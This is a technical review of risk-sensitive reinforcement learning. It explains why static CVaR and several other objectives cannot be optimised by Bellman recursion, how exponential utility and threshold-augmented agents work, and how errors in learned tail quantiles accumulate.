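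CVaR violates independence. Suppose the objective is the 20% CVaR, and a start state leads with equal probability to one of two states. The first always gives a reward of 10. In the second, the agent chooses between a certain reward of 1 and a gamble that gives 0 with probability 0.2 and 10 otherwise.

| | Sure 1 | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 20% CVaR in the choice state | 1 | 0 |
| 20% CVaR from the start state | 1 | 5 |

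In the choice state, the worst fifth of the gamble's outcomes are all 0, so the algorithm takes the sure 1. From the start, however, the gamble leads to a return of 0 only 10% of the time, so the worst fifth of returns is half 0s and half 10s, which averages 5. If the agent takes the sure 1, half of all episodes return 1, so the worst fifth of returns are all 1. The algorithm therefore gets a CVaR of 1 at the start, while the gamble would have given 5.

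No single policy is best from both states. An agent that plans from the start intends to gamble in the choice state, but if it plans again on reaching that state, it decides not to. More accurate distributions would not help, because these are already exact. The policy that is better from the start also needs no memory, since it only has to gamble in the choice state.

Mean minus half the variance fails in the same way. A sure 1 scores 1, and a coin flip between 0 and 4 scores 2 − 2 = 0. Mixing each option evenly with a sure 10 changes the scores to −4.625 and −3, so the coin flip now scores higher. The sure 1 is further from the 10 than the coin flip's mean of 2 is, and the variance term penalises that distance even though neither option has become riskier.

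Adding the reward leads to the **translation** condition, under which adding the same constant to both options must not reverse their order. The algorithm works backwards, so it picks each action without access to the reward the agent will have collected by then.

CVaR passes this test, because adding 5 to every return adds 5 to the CVaR. Many other reasonable objectives fail it. Suppose the agent maximises the average square root of its return, a common way to model caution about money. A sure 4 scores 2 and a coin flip between 0 and 10 scores about 1.58, so the agent takes the 4. If it has already collected 100, the scores are 10.20 and 10.24, so it should take the coin flip. Maximising the probability of finishing at 0 or above also fails the test. A sure 0 beats a coin flip between −10 and 10, but an agent that has already lost 5 can only reach the target by taking the coin flip.

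### Why only the mean and exponential utilities remain

The paper's main theorem is that the mean and the exponential utilities are the only continuous statistics that are Bellman optimisable. A statistic is continuous here if a small change in the distribution, in Wasserstein-1 distance, changes the statistic only slightly. Statistics that always rank distributions in the same order count as one, since they lead to the same choices.

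The proof first uses independence. In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that any continuous ranking with this property orders distributions by E[f(Z)], the average of some function f of the return Z. This excludes CVaR and mean minus variance, but still allows many choices of f, including the square root.

Translation then determines the shape of f. Take a coin flip between 0 and h, and let φ(h) be the sure payment that ranks exactly equal to it:

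f(φ(h)) = ½ f(0) + ½ f(h)

By translation, the two must still tie after adding any amount x to both:

f(x + φ(h)) = ½ f(x) + ½ f(x + h)

Now differentiate with respect to h and set h to 0. Since φ(0) = 0, the first derivative gives φ′(0) = ½. Differentiating a second time gives

½ f″(x) = φ″(0) f′(x) + ¼ f″(x)

which simplifies to f″(x) = 4φ″(0) f′(x). The factor 4φ″(0) is a single number that doesn't depend on x. If it is zero, f is a straight line and the objective is the mean. If it is some other number λ, f must be exp(λx), apart from a constant factor and an added constant, and the objective is the exponential utility.

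The agent's attitude to a gamble must not depend on how much it already has. Under exponential utility with λ = −0.1, a coin flip between 0 and 10 is worth a certain 3.80, and a coin flip between 100 and 110 is worth 103.80. Under square-root utility, the same flips are worth 2.50 and 104.94.

Planners could already optimise both remaining objectives without storing distributions. Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, solved the exponential case by ordinary backward calculation. Learning the whole return distribution therefore adds no continuous objective that this kind of planning can optimise exactly. Marthe and colleagues still see other benefits in distributional agents, for example more stable learning.

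The theorem covers undiscounted episodes of fixed length and policies that choose actions using only the current state and time. Bäuerle and Rieder (2014) showed in *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* that many other utilities become solvable if the policy may also depend on the reward collected so far. This removes the need for the translation condition, but Ávila Pires and colleagues proved that a version of independence is still necessary.

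A statistic counts as optimisable only if it works in every environment, so failing this test does not imply a large loss in any particular one. For example, if nothing is random until the last action, picking the action with the highest CVaR at each step finds the policy with the highest CVaR.

### Quantiles, the worst case and dynamic CVaR

The theorem does not cover quantiles because they are not continuous. If the gamble's chance of paying 0 drops from 20% to 19.9%, the distribution moves by only 0.01 in Wasserstein-1 distance, but its 20% quantile jumps from 0 to 10. The two conditions still apply to discontinuous statistics, and quantiles violate independence. In the choice state, the 20% quantile is 1 for the sure payment and 0 for the gamble, but from the start state it is 1 for the sure payment and 10 for the gamble.

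The worst possible return is also discontinuous, since a one-in-a-billion chance of −98 can change it, but it passes both tests. Mixing a third distribution into both options can turn a strict preference into a tie but can't reverse it. A planner can therefore maximise the worst case exactly. Exponential utility approaches this objective as λ goes to minus infinity.

Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, derive nearly the same list without involving actions or assuming continuity. They extend a 2009 theorem by Kupper and Schachermayer from mathematical finance. In their setting, the risk of a position depends only on the distribution of its final outcome, adding a fixed sum of cash changes the risk by that sum, and any loss with a positive probability counts as a risk. They also require time consistency, which means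 that replacing an uncertain future with the risk value it will have tomorrow does not change its risk value today. Even with only two periods, these requirements rule out everything except the mean, the exponential utilities and the worst case.

This supports the claim that CVaR's failure does not come from a technicality in one proof. It does not apply to quantiles, because a quantile violates one of the assumptions by ignoring any loss rarer than its level, so the counterexample to independence is still necessary for them.

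Dynamic CVaR is time-consistent because it is defined by a backward recursion. The theorems do not apply to it because it is not a statistic of the return. In the earlier example of two coin flips, dynamic CVaR is 0 if the agent sees the flips one at a time but 0.5 if it learns only the total at the end, although the return has the same distribution in both cases. Beiglböck and colleagues show that planners can chain together a wide range of one-step risk measures, including CVaR, if the risk value may depend on the timing of information in this way.

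*Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) summarises all this by calling exponential utility "the only risk measure admitting a dynamic programming decomposition". This is nearly right for static objectives, but it omits the worst case and the restriction on what the policy may depend on.

| Objective | Independence | Translation | Bellman optimisable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Yes | Yes | Yes |
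| Exponential utility | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Worst possible return | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Quantile | No | Yes | No |
| Static CVaR (α below 100%) | No | Yes | No |
| Mean minus half the variance | No | Yes | No |
| Average square root of the return | Yes | No | No |
| Probability of reaching a threshold | Yes | No | No |

### Computing exponential utility

For exponential utility, the planner needs one number for each state, action and step. Write U(R) for the exponential utility of the immediate reward. The recursion is

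Q(x, a) = U(R) + (1/λ) log Σ p(x′) exp(λ max Q(x′, a′))

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available at the next state, and the values on the right belong to the next step. It has the same form as the equation for the mean, except that it averages the exponentials of the next values and then takes the logarithm.

In the CVaR counterexample, with λ = −0.1, the gamble is worth 7.05 in the choice state and the sure payment is worth 1. From the start state, mixing in the sure 10 raises these values to 8.41 and 4.52. With λ = −2, the agent is much more cautious and values the sure payment above the gamble, at 1 against 0.80 in the choice state and 1.35 against 1.15 from the start. Each agent therefore ranks the two options the same way from both states.

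An agent can also learn these values from experience. Marthe and colleagues describe a variant of Q-learning, a standard method for learning the mean value of each action, that moves the exponential of the stored value towards the exponential of the observed target. It stores no distribution, but it still has to encounter the disasters. For B, the earlier gamble with a 1% chance of −98, and λ = −0.1,

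E[exp(λ × return)] = 0.99 × exp(−0.2) + 0.01 × exp(9.8) ≈ 0.8 + 180.3

so nearly the whole average comes from the 1% of outcomes that are disasters.

With the correct probabilities, B is worth about −52 at this λ, as before, but about 0.30 at λ = −0.01. A pays a sure 1, so both agents choose it, but the first prefers it much more strongly. If B paid an extra 2 in every outcome, its values would rise to about −50 and 2.30, and only the agent with λ = −0.01 would switch to B, accepting a 1% chance of disaster.

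### Choosing λ, and using it to reach CVaR

The main practical drawback is that λ has no obvious meaning. A designer can ask for the average of the worst 5% of episodes, but few people know whether they want a λ of −0.1 or −0.01.

The usual guide to choosing λ is the exponential utility of a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², which is μ + λσ²/2. (Marthe and colleagues' 2023 paper omits the ½, which doubles the apparent penalty for risk.) This value equals the 5% quantile when λ is about −3.29/σ, which is −0.33 for a standard deviation of 10 and −0.033 for a standard deviation of 100. The right λ therefore depends on the scale of the rewards and on how variable the returns turn out to be.

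For other distributions, the formula is only an approximation for small λ, and rare disasters make it unreliable because exponential utility is much more sensitive to the tail than the variance is. B has a variance of 99, so at λ = −0.1 the formula gives −3.95, but the true value is −52.

*Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (Marthe, Bounan and colleagues, 2025) avoids choosing λ in advance. It proves that the best policy changes at only finitely many values of λ, so one can compute all the policies that are optimal for some λ. The designer then evaluates each policy on the list by its CVaR, or by another relevant measure, and keeps the best.

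The test used a simulated shop with room for 10 items, where the policy chooses how much stock to order at each of 10 steps. Of the 20 policies on the list, the best had a 5% CVaR of 32.54, compared with 31.45 for the policy with the highest mean. The difference was larger in the far tail. The probability of earning no more than a quarter of the best mean return was about 13 in a million for the best policy on the list and 111 in a million for the policy with the highest mean. But a policy that also tracked past earnings could reduce it to 0.6 in a million.

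Exponential utility can therefore lead to policies with a better tail, but the policy with the highest CVaR may not be on the list. Exponential utility does give a lower bound on CVaR. For any negative λ, CVaR at level α is at least the exponential utility minus (1/λ) log α, and λ can be chosen to maximise this bound. The 2025 paper notes that such bounds are tighter when the tails are light. For B, the best bound on the 5% CVaR is about −75, while the CVaR itself is −18. A designer who relied on the bound would greatly overestimate the danger of the rare disasters that CVaR is meant to capture.

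### Discounting makes risk aversion fade

Everything so far assumes no discounting. With discounting, the ranking of two options must also stay the same when both returns are multiplied by γ. The mean and the worst case meet this condition because they are scaled by γ too. Exponential utility does not, because shrinking the returns has the same effect on choices as moving λ closer to zero, which can change the ranking.

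A planner can correct for this with the shrinking coefficients mentioned earlier, which one can derive as follows. At step h, the total return is the reward already collected plus γʰ times G, where G is the return from that step on. Therefore

exp(λ × total) = exp(λ × collected) × exp(λγʰ × G)

The agent can no longer affect the first factor, so to maximise the exponential utility of the total, it should maximise the exponential utility of G with coefficient λγʰ. Marthe and colleagues (2023) print the exponent as −h, which would make the agent *more* cautious as time passes. The derivation gives +h, which agrees with the full recursion in *RASR* (Hau, Petrik and colleagues, 2022).

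The agent therefore becomes less cautious over time. With γ = 0.99, a coefficient λ that starts at −0.1 is about −0.037 after 100 steps and −0.01 after 230. If the agent can choose between A and the version of B that gives an extra 2, it refuses B at the first step but accepts it at step 230, in the same state with the same options. This policy is correct for the stated objective, since discounting reduces a loss of 98 at step 230 to about 10 in the total. But if a robot can injure someone, an accident at step 230 is as bad as one at the first step.

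Keeping λ fixed does not solve the problem. *Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost* (2012) gives a numerical example in which a decision-maker with a fixed λ plans to take one of two uncertain costs a year from now, but switches to the other when the time comes, even though only the date has changed.

The best policy must therefore depend on the time as well as the state, even if the task never ends. Jaquette (1976) had already found in *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes* that optimal policies for exponential utility need not be stationary, so they may choose different actions in the same state at different times. By contrast, Zhang (2016) notes in *Continuous-time Markov decision processes with exponential utility* that a discounted problem with finitely many states and actions always has a stationary policy that optimises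 the mean return. C51, QR-DQN and IQN rely on this, since their networks receive the state but not the time. Replacing the mean with an exponential utility at a fixed λ would not, in general, make these agents optimise the exponential utility of their discounted return.

Without discounting, a stationary policy can again be optimal. In *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024) proved that some stationary policy is optimal for exponential utility of the undiscounted total reward if the process is certain to end eventually. They suggest that total reward may be the better criterion for many risk-averse applications.

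## Theory: what picking the best-CVaR action at each step achieves

Designers of risk-averse distributional agents mostly use the rule from IQN, which is to take the action in each state whose learned return distribution has the highest CVaR. The agent also uses this rule to pick the next action for the training target, so it learns the return distribution of the policy it is following.

Static CVaR is not Bellman optimisable, so picking the action with the best CVaR at each step cannot maximise it in every environment. Lim and Malik showed with two small examples that this rule does not maximise dynamic CVaR in general either, and that its loss in static CVaR is not always small.

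### A safe choice that worsens the tail

In one of their examples, there is a 0.7 probability that the episode ends immediately with a reward of 1, whatever the agent does. Otherwise the agent gets no reward and moves to a second state, where it chooses between a certain reward of 0.01 and a gamble that gives 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3. There is no discounting, and the objective is the 20% CVaR.

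In the second state, the worst fifth of the gamble's outcomes are all 0, so the rule picks the sure 0.01. From the start, the episode then returns 0.01 with probability 0.3 and 1 otherwise, so its CVaR is 0.01. If the agent gambled instead, the episode would return 0 only after two bad outcomes, which happens with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and 1 otherwise. The worst 20% of episodes would then include the 9% that return 0 and another 11% that return 1, for a CVaR of 0.11 / 0.2 = 0.55.

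A risk-neutral agent would take the gamble because its mean is 0.7. It would get both a higher CVaR and a higher mean (0.91 against 0.703) than the agent that tries to maximise CVaR.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?*, criticised the same rule independently. They considered all risk measures that reweight the quantiles of the return, a family that includes CVaR, and proved that the rule is not guaranteed to reach the best value unless the measure amounts to the mean. In their example, the agent chooses twice between a sure −5 and a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. The objective is the 10% CVaR. At the second choice, the gamble's CVaR is −10, so the rule takes the −5. At the first choice, gambling would now give a CVaR of −15 and playing safe gives −10, so the rule plays safe again and loses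 10 for certain. Gambling twice returns 200, 90 or −20 with probabilities of 81%, 18% and 1%, so its CVaR is

(0.01 × (−20) + 0.09 × 90) / 0.1 = 79

(The paper prints 7.9, which seems to be a slipped decimal point.)

The shortfall from following the rule grows with episode length, because good outcomes in some independent gambles partly offset bad outcomes in others, and the rule takes little account of this. With ten such choices, following the rule would mean a certain loss of 50, while gambling every time would give a 10% CVaR of about 687.

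The rule can be too risky as well as too cautious. Suppose the start state leads with equal probability to a state that pays 0 or to one where the agent chooses between a sure 4 and a gamble that pays −10 with probability 0.1 and 20 otherwise. At the 20% level, the gamble's CVaR is (0.1 × (−10) + 0.1 × 20) / 0.2 = 5, so the rule gambles. But from the start state, gambling gives a 5% chance of −10 and a static CVaR of −2.5, compared with 0 for taking the sure 4. The payoffs of 20 that offset the loss in the choice state's CVaR fall outside the worst 20% of outcomes from the start.

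### Not dynamic CVaR either

In Lim and Malik's other example, the agent makes its only choice at the start. It can take a sure 0.01 and stop, or it can continue. If it continues, then with probability 0.7 it reaches a state that pays 1. Otherwise it reaches a state that pays 0 with probability 0.3 and 1 with probability 0.7. The chance of a return of 0 from continuing is again 9%, so the learned distribution for continuing has a 20% CVaR of 0.55, and an agent following the rule continues.

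Dynamic CVaR ranks the options in the opposite order. The less favourable state has value 0, because the worst fifth of its outcomes are all 0. One step earlier, the worst fifth of transitions all lead to that state, so continuing is worth 0, which is less than the sure 0.01.

| Example at the 20% level | Rule's choice | Best for static CVaR | Best for dynamic CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice in the second state | Sure 0.01 | Gamble | Sure 0.01 |
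| Choice in the first state | Gamble | Gamble | Sure 0.01 |

The rule computes the CVaR of a full return distribution, as static CVaR requires, but it does so again in every state, as if the episode had just begun.

### Plans that the agent abandons

An agent is time-inconsistent if it will not carry out the plan it preferred at the start, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Gagne and Dayan (2021) illustrate this in *Two steps to risk sensitivity* for the same rule, which they call fixed CVaR. In their example, an action returns 2 with probability 0.9 and leads to a second choice with probability 0.1. That choice is between a sure 0 and a gamble that returns −2 with probability 0.1 and 1 otherwise.

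Measured from the start, a plan with the gamble has a 10% CVaR of (0.01 × (−2) + 0.09 × 1) / 0.1 = 0.7, and a plan with the sure 0 has a 10% CVaR of 0, so the agent should plan to gamble. But at the second choice, the gamble's own 10% CVaR is −2, so the agent takes the sure 0.

One solution is to commit to the original plan. Viewed from the start, every outcome of the second choice is among the worst 10%, so an agent following the plan should judge that choice by the CVaR at level 100%, which is the mean. The gamble's mean is 0.7. Dynamic CVaR is also consistent, but it can be too cautious. In a variant of the problem with more steps, Gagne and Dayan found that it accepts a certain loss of 4 to avoid an extremely remote chance of losing 5.

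Once an episode has gone so badly that it is sure to be among the worst 10%, an agent consistent with static CVaR should maximise its mean return from then on, with no extra caution, which a safety engineer may not want.

The reward collected so far matters for the same reason. Suppose an agent wants to minimize its expected shortfall below a total of 10, and its last choice is between a sure 4 and a fair coin flip for 0 or 10.

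| Collected so far | Still needed | Expected shortfall with the sure 4 | Expected shortfall with the coin flip | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Either |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 | Sure 4 |
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 5 | Coin flip |

The state and the options are the same in all three rows, so a network that receives only the state must produce the same output for each.

### Tracking a threshold

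Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, showed how to optimise static CVaR with state augmentation. They start from the earlier formula for CVaR as a maximum over thresholds:

CVaR = max over s of { s − (1/α) E[(s − Z)₊] }

Here (s − Z)₊ is the shortfall of the return Z below s, or 0 if there is none. For a fixed s, the best policy is the one with the smallest expected shortfall. This is the average of a fixed function of the return, so it satisfies independence. It fails the translation condition, but the agent can make up for that by keeping track of the reward already collected. If it receives a reward r and the return from the next state is G, then

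(s − r − γG)₊ = γ × ((s − r)/γ − G)₊

After each step, the agent therefore replaces the threshold s with (s − r)/γ and continues to minimise the expected shortfall below the new threshold. The state and threshold together contain everything the agent needs from the past.

In Lim and Malik's first example, let the starting threshold be 1. The agent reaches the second state without any reward, so the threshold there is still 1. The sure 0.01 falls short by 0.99 and the gamble by 0.3 on average, so the agent gambles. Its CVaR is 1 − (0.3 × 0.3)/0.2 = 0.55.

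Finding the right starting threshold is a second optimisation problem. The best threshold for a given policy is the α-quantile of its return, so one approach is to find the best policy for the current threshold, set the threshold to that policy's quantile, and repeat. Lim and Malik describe this procedure, but it can stop too early, even in their own example. If the threshold starts at 0.01, the sure payment has no shortfall and the gamble has a shortfall of 0.003, so the agent takes the sure payment. The 20% quantile of its return is then 0.01, so the threshold stays the same in the next round. A starting threshold above about 0.014 would have led to the gamble, so a reliable method has to try many starting thresholds.

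Giving the agent memory does not solve the problem unless the criterion changes too. Zhou and colleagues propose letting the agent's choice depend on the whole history of states and actions, and maximising the CVaR of the total return given that history. They mostly analyse environments where each action leads to a known next state and only the rewards are random. But in Lim and Malik's example, whether the agent reaches the second state is also random. An agent that remembers how it got there still finds a CVaR of 0 for the gamble, given that history, and still takes the 0.01.

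### Lim and Malik's cheaper algorithm

The threshold can be any real number, so augmentation turns even a small table of states into an infinite one. Lim and Malik add that a standard learning method might have to experience the same transition many times with different thresholds. Their algorithm avoids most of this cost by storing one return distribution per state and action, as QR-DQN does, and using the threshold only to choose actions:

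1. In the first state, take the action with the highest CVaR, and set s to the α-quantile of its distribution.
2. After each reward r, replace s with (s − r)/γ.
3. In each later state, take the action with the smallest expected shortfall below s, according to the stored distributions.

In training, the agent records the threshold along with each transition and uses it to choose the next action for the target. The rest of the algorithm is QR-DQN.

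A single distribution per state can be correct only if the agent's behaviour from that state onward does not depend on the threshold. Lim and Malik therefore assume that static CVaR has a unique optimal policy, and that this policy depends only on the current state. If the thresholds used in training also occur under this policy, the update leaves the return distributions of the policy's chosen actions unchanged. A stronger condition extends this result to the actions the policy does not choose.

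These results show that the correct answer is stable, but not that training will find it. Lim and Malik leave convergence as an open question. In the worked example, an agent whose current policy takes the sure 0.01 computes a starting threshold of 0.01, stores it with its transitions, and so keeps training towards the sure 0.01. This wrong solution is also stable. The theorem does not exclude it, because the theorem assumes thresholds that occur under the optimal policy, which is unknown during training. Lim and Malik also note that stored thresholds may become outdated as the policy changes.

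They observed that the method converged on simple problems with known solutions, in some cases even when the optimal policy depended on the past. They also compared it with the usual rule in three larger experiments.

The first task had three decisions in a row, each between a reward with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 and a reward with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4. With γ = 0.9, the best policy that ignores past rewards always takes the first option if α is above about 63% and always takes the second if α is lower. The usual rule already takes the second option in the last decision when α is below about 83%, because it treats that decision as a complete episode. The new method had a higher CVaR at every level tested, but these levels were all at least 50%, so the test had little to do with rare disasters.

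In the second experiment, agents chose when to exercise a stock option. They trained on simulated prices fitted to ten large American stocks from 2005 to 2015. On new simulated prices and on real ones from 2016 to 2019, the new method did better than both the usual rule and a risk-neutral agent, and the gap was largest at low levels of α. The real prices provided only ten episodes of 100 days per stock, so the worst fifth for each stock was two episodes.

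In the third, Lim and Malik trained IQN agents on the Atari game Asterix for 30 million steps, with the 25% CVaR as the objective. In 100 test episodes for each of three training runs, the new method generally had the best CVaR. The usual rule did worse than the risk-neutral agent on both the mean and the CVaR. Lim and Malik caution that longer training might change the outcome.

Zhou and colleagues tested Lim and Malik's algorithm on a small grid where each step subtracts 2 from the total reward, some squares add a guaranteed 20, and others add 100 with probability 0.75. The usual rule settled on a path through the guaranteed rewards. Zhou and colleagues' method found the best path, while Lim and Malik's algorithm found one only slightly better than the usual rule's. Zhou and colleagues attribute this shortfall to approximations in how the algorithm estimates CVaR.

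### Distributions for every threshold

Ávila Pires and colleagues drop the restriction on the optimal policy by learning a separate return distribution for each pair of state and threshold. They reverse the threshold's sign and call the result the "stock". They proved that distributional dynamic programming on these state-stock pairs, followed by a search over a grid of starting stocks, can get as close as desired to the best static CVaR. The designer still has to choose the grid's range for each problem.

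They showed that, for episodes of limited length, this kind of planning can optimise an objective exactly when the objective satisfies independence and keeps the same ranking when returns are multiplied by γ. Expected shortfall meets both conditions. It meets the second because multiplying the return and the threshold by γ also multiplies the shortfall by γ, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

For discounted tasks that may never end, the proof needs a third condition, that the objective changes at most in proportion to a small change in the return distribution. CVaR also meets this condition, so the guarantee holds for it. It is still unknown whether the condition is necessary and whether an optimal return distribution always exists. The guarantee applies only to the value of the objective, and the return distributions may keep changing if several are equally good.

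Some form of continuity seems necessary. Ávila Pires and colleagues consider an agent that wants to maximise the probability of a return above 0. It can collect a reward of 1 and finish, or wait. The discounted reward stays above 0 however long the agent waits, so waiting one more step always looks as good as finishing. Even a planner that starts from the correct answer can end up with a policy that waits forever and returns 0. A designer who sets a minimum acceptable return instead of using CVaR could run into this problem.

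*Beyond CVaR* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) extends the approach to spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of CVaR at different levels, such as half the mean plus half the 20% CVaR. One threshold is no longer enough, so the agent tracks both the reward collected so far and the current discount factor. The algorithm alternates between finding a policy for a fixed estimate of the return distribution from the starting state and updating that estimate from the new policy. Moghimi and Ku proved that the value it optimises never gets worse between rounds and is a lower bound on the best possible value. They did not prove that it reaches the best value, and the threshold stuck at 0.01 shows how alternation can miss it even for plain CVaR. A full search would have to cover every quantile in the objective, which they consider impractical.

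*Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* addresses a different weakness. In Bäuerle and Ott's formulation, the agent gets no signal until the episode ends, when the shortfall becomes known. In a task that never ends, the update only multiplies the next state's value by γ. If the initial values are bounded, repeated updates shrink them all toward zero, and the agent learns nothing. The true values don't shrink this way because they are unbounded, since the shortfall grows with the threshold.

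The 2026 paper solves this by rewarding the agent at each step for reducing how far below the threshold it would end up if it received nothing more. If the agent is 5 below the threshold and receives 2, its reward is 2. If it is 3 above the threshold and loses 10, its penalty is 7. These rewards and penalties add up to the same objective, and repeated updates now converge to the correct values from any bounded starting point.

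To compute the values, the method rounds thresholds to a grid, and the resulting loss in CVaR is at most

γ/(1 − γ) × (grid spacing) / α

If rewards lie between −1 and 0 and γ is 0.99, returns lie between −100 and 0. The grid has to cover thresholds from −100 to 100, so 5,000 points give a spacing of 0.04. At the 5% level, the bound is about 79, which guarantees very little. Actual errors can be much smaller. In the paper's tests on a small grid world with craters, the upper and lower estimates of CVaR converged as the threshold grid became finer, and at low α the resulting policies had a better CVaR than the risk-neutral policy. These tests used only tables of values, not neural networks.

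### Tracking the risk level instead

Some researchers have tried to track the risk level, as in the committed version of Gagne and Dayan's agent, where the level went from 10% to 100%. A level lies between 0 and 1, so it is easier to put on a grid than a threshold, which could be any number. Chow, Tamar and colleagues proposed a planning algorithm that tracks the level in 2015, and many later methods built on it. In 2023, Hau, Delage and colleagues found examples where the algorithm returns the wrong policy. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* explains the cause.

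The algorithm treats CVaR as a game against an adversary who can make bad outcomes more likely, up to 1/α times their true probability. If the adversary raises the probability of a next state, the risk level there rises by the same factor. This calculation is correct for a policy that ignores the risk level, but if the policy reacts to the level, the adversary's move also changes the agent's action.

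Suppose the start state leads with equal odds to a sure 10 or to a choice between a sure 4 and a fair coin flip for 0 or 20. The objective is the 50% CVaR. If the agent takes the sure 4, the worst half of episodes all return 4, so the CVaR is 4. If it flips the coin, the worst half is split evenly between returns of 0 and 10, so the CVaR is 5. No policy can do better than 5, but the algorithm computes 6.25 because it assumes that the agent will flip the coin when the adversary sets the level in the choice state above 62.5% and take the sure 4 when the level is below that. The adversary's best response is to set the level at 62.5%, where both options are worth 4. But there is no adversary when the policy is run, and the agent has to take one action or the other.

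The paper proved that the computed value is never below the policy's true CVaR. Overestimating is worse for safety than underestimating, because it can make the agent look less risky than it is.

The same paper also proved that in some environments no single policy based on the risk level is optimal for every starting level. In its example, agents that start at levels of 25%, 50% and 75% all reach the same state with a level of 50%, but each needs a different action there. Thresholds avoid this problem because the expected shortfall below s does not depend on α. A planner can therefore solve for all thresholds once and use α only to choose the starting threshold.

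### What augmentation still requires

Augmentation gives the agent the right objective, but the agent still has to estimate expected shortfalls, which depend on the tail. An agent that stores the earlier gamble B as 32 quantiles loses the rare −98. It then computes a shortfall of zero below a threshold of 2 and prefers B to a sure 1. The CVaR formula also multiplies any error in the estimated shortfall by 1/α.

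Ávila Pires and colleagues saw the effect of such errors in a deep agent that adds the stock to QR-DQN's inputs. On a four-by-four grid, the agent could go to a safe exit with a reward of 1 or a better one with a reward of 3, with random penalties of 2 on the way. They trained 30 agents and ran each for 200 episodes at each risk level. The agents mostly behaved as intended, and the same network became more cautious when only the starting stock changed. In some episodes, however, an agent returned 0, which is a poor result at any risk level. Estimation errors had led it to predict no shortfall for any action, so it moved at random. Each step without a reward divided the threshold by γ = 0.997, so the threshold rose 35% over 100 such steps and eventually exceeded any reward the agent could still get.

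Direct comparisons between augmented agents and agents that follow the usual rule have mixed results. Moghimi and Ku tested both kinds of agent on a simulated trading task and a moon-landing task with random wind. The table shows average returns, with the standard deviation across training runs for the 20% CVaR.

| Training objective | Trading: mean | Trading: 20% CVaR | Landing: mean | Landing: 20% CVaR |
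|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, standard QR-DQN | 1.40 | −1.76 ± 0.27 | 32.73 | −24.79 ± 23.39 |
| 20% CVaR, usual rule | 0.40 | −0.17 ± 0.03 | 18.53 | −18.82 ± 31.68 |
| 20% CVaR, augmented | 0.56 | −0.21 ± 0.04 | 22.28 | −13.51 ± 14.54 |
| Mean, augmented | 1.43 | −1.36 ± 0.09 | 27.36 | −8.07 ± 17.36 |
| Half mean, half 20% CVaR, augmented | 1.11 | −0.68 ± 0.19 | 31.70 | −2.85 ± 20.63 |

In trading, the usual rule was at least as good as the augmented agent at the 20% CVaR, although its mean was lower. At the 50% level, the augmented agent was clearly better, with a CVaR of 0.27 against 0.14. In the landing task, the differences were smaller than the variation between training runs, and the augmented agent trained for the 20% CVaR had a worse average 20% CVaR than the one trained for the mean. Moghimi and Ku explain that an agent that optimises only the tail ignores what it could learn from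 its successful episodes, so it is more likely to settle on a poor policy. Giving some weight to the mean helps.

Augmentation also means the agent has to learn good behaviour for many thresholds. Ávila Pires and colleagues found that varying the starting stock at random during training was essential. The 2026 method with rewards at every step reduces the need for new experience. The agent can calculate the next threshold from the current one and the observed reward, so it can use each recorded transition to update every threshold on its grid. This takes more computation but no further steps in the environment. However, the agent still can't learn about disasters that are missing from the recorded transitions.

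## Error bounds and small test problems: how wrong learned tail quantiles can be

An agent with the right objective can still choose badly if its estimate of the tail is wrong. That estimate has four sources of error. The agent projects the return distribution onto its storage format at every update, which introduces small errors that accumulate. It may store too few quantiles to represent a rare outcome. Its data may contain too few rare outcomes to estimate how often they happen. Its neural network may not reproduce the targets it is trained on. Researchers have proved bounds on the first three errors for a fixed policy when each state has its own table entry, and some test problems are small enough to work out exactly.

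### How projection errors accumulate

Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.99, so that returns lie between −100 and 100. An agent stores 200 quantiles. Replacing a distribution by its 200 quantiles moves it by at most 0.5 in Wasserstein-1 distance, which is the range of 200 divided by twice the number of quantiles. But the agent does this at every update, and each target already contains the errors of earlier updates, discounted by γ. In the worst case they add up to

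0.5 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.5 / 0.01 = 50

*An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (Rowland, Munos and colleagues, 2023) proves an error bound for the distributions that QR-DQN's learning rule converges to when it runs on a table of states. The bound is a quarter of the range of returns.

The older bound was much looser. In their 2019 paper, Rowland and colleagues proved that the average error over K stored quantiles is at most

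2R(5 − 2γ) / ((1 − γ)²K)

where R is the largest possible reward. With the numbers above this is 302, although no quantile can be wrong by more than 200. Their proof allows an error of up to 3 at each update where the later one allows 0.5. For C51's format, with K values spread evenly over the range of returns, they bound the average error in the stored statistics by γ / (2(1 − γ)(K − 1)). With 51 values this is 0.99. The statistics themselves lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem excludes almost nothing.

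These bounds assume that every update in every state adds as much error as it possibly could, which won't happen in most environments, so a loose bound isn't evidence of a large error. For example, if everything after the tenth step is deterministic, the 2023 bound falls from 50 to 4.8, because quantiles pass through deterministic steps without loss. C51's format still spreads probability at those steps, so Rowland and colleagues suggest quantiles for environments with mostly deterministic transitions.

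### What an average over quantiles hides

If the error averages 0.5 over 200 quantiles, one of them could be wrong by 100 and the rest correct. For example, a start state might lead to a risky state 60% of the time and otherwise to a certain payoff of 10, with no discounting. The risky state pays −100 with probability 0.4% and 10 otherwise. Its lowest stored quantile, at level 0.25%, is correctly −100, but the agent assigns that value a probability of 0.5%. The agent therefore computes a 0.3% chance of −100 at the start state and sets the lowest quantile there to −100. The true chance is 0.24%, which is below 0.25%, so the correct quantile is 10. That quantile is wrong by 110, but the average error over all 200 of the start state's quantiles is only 0.55.

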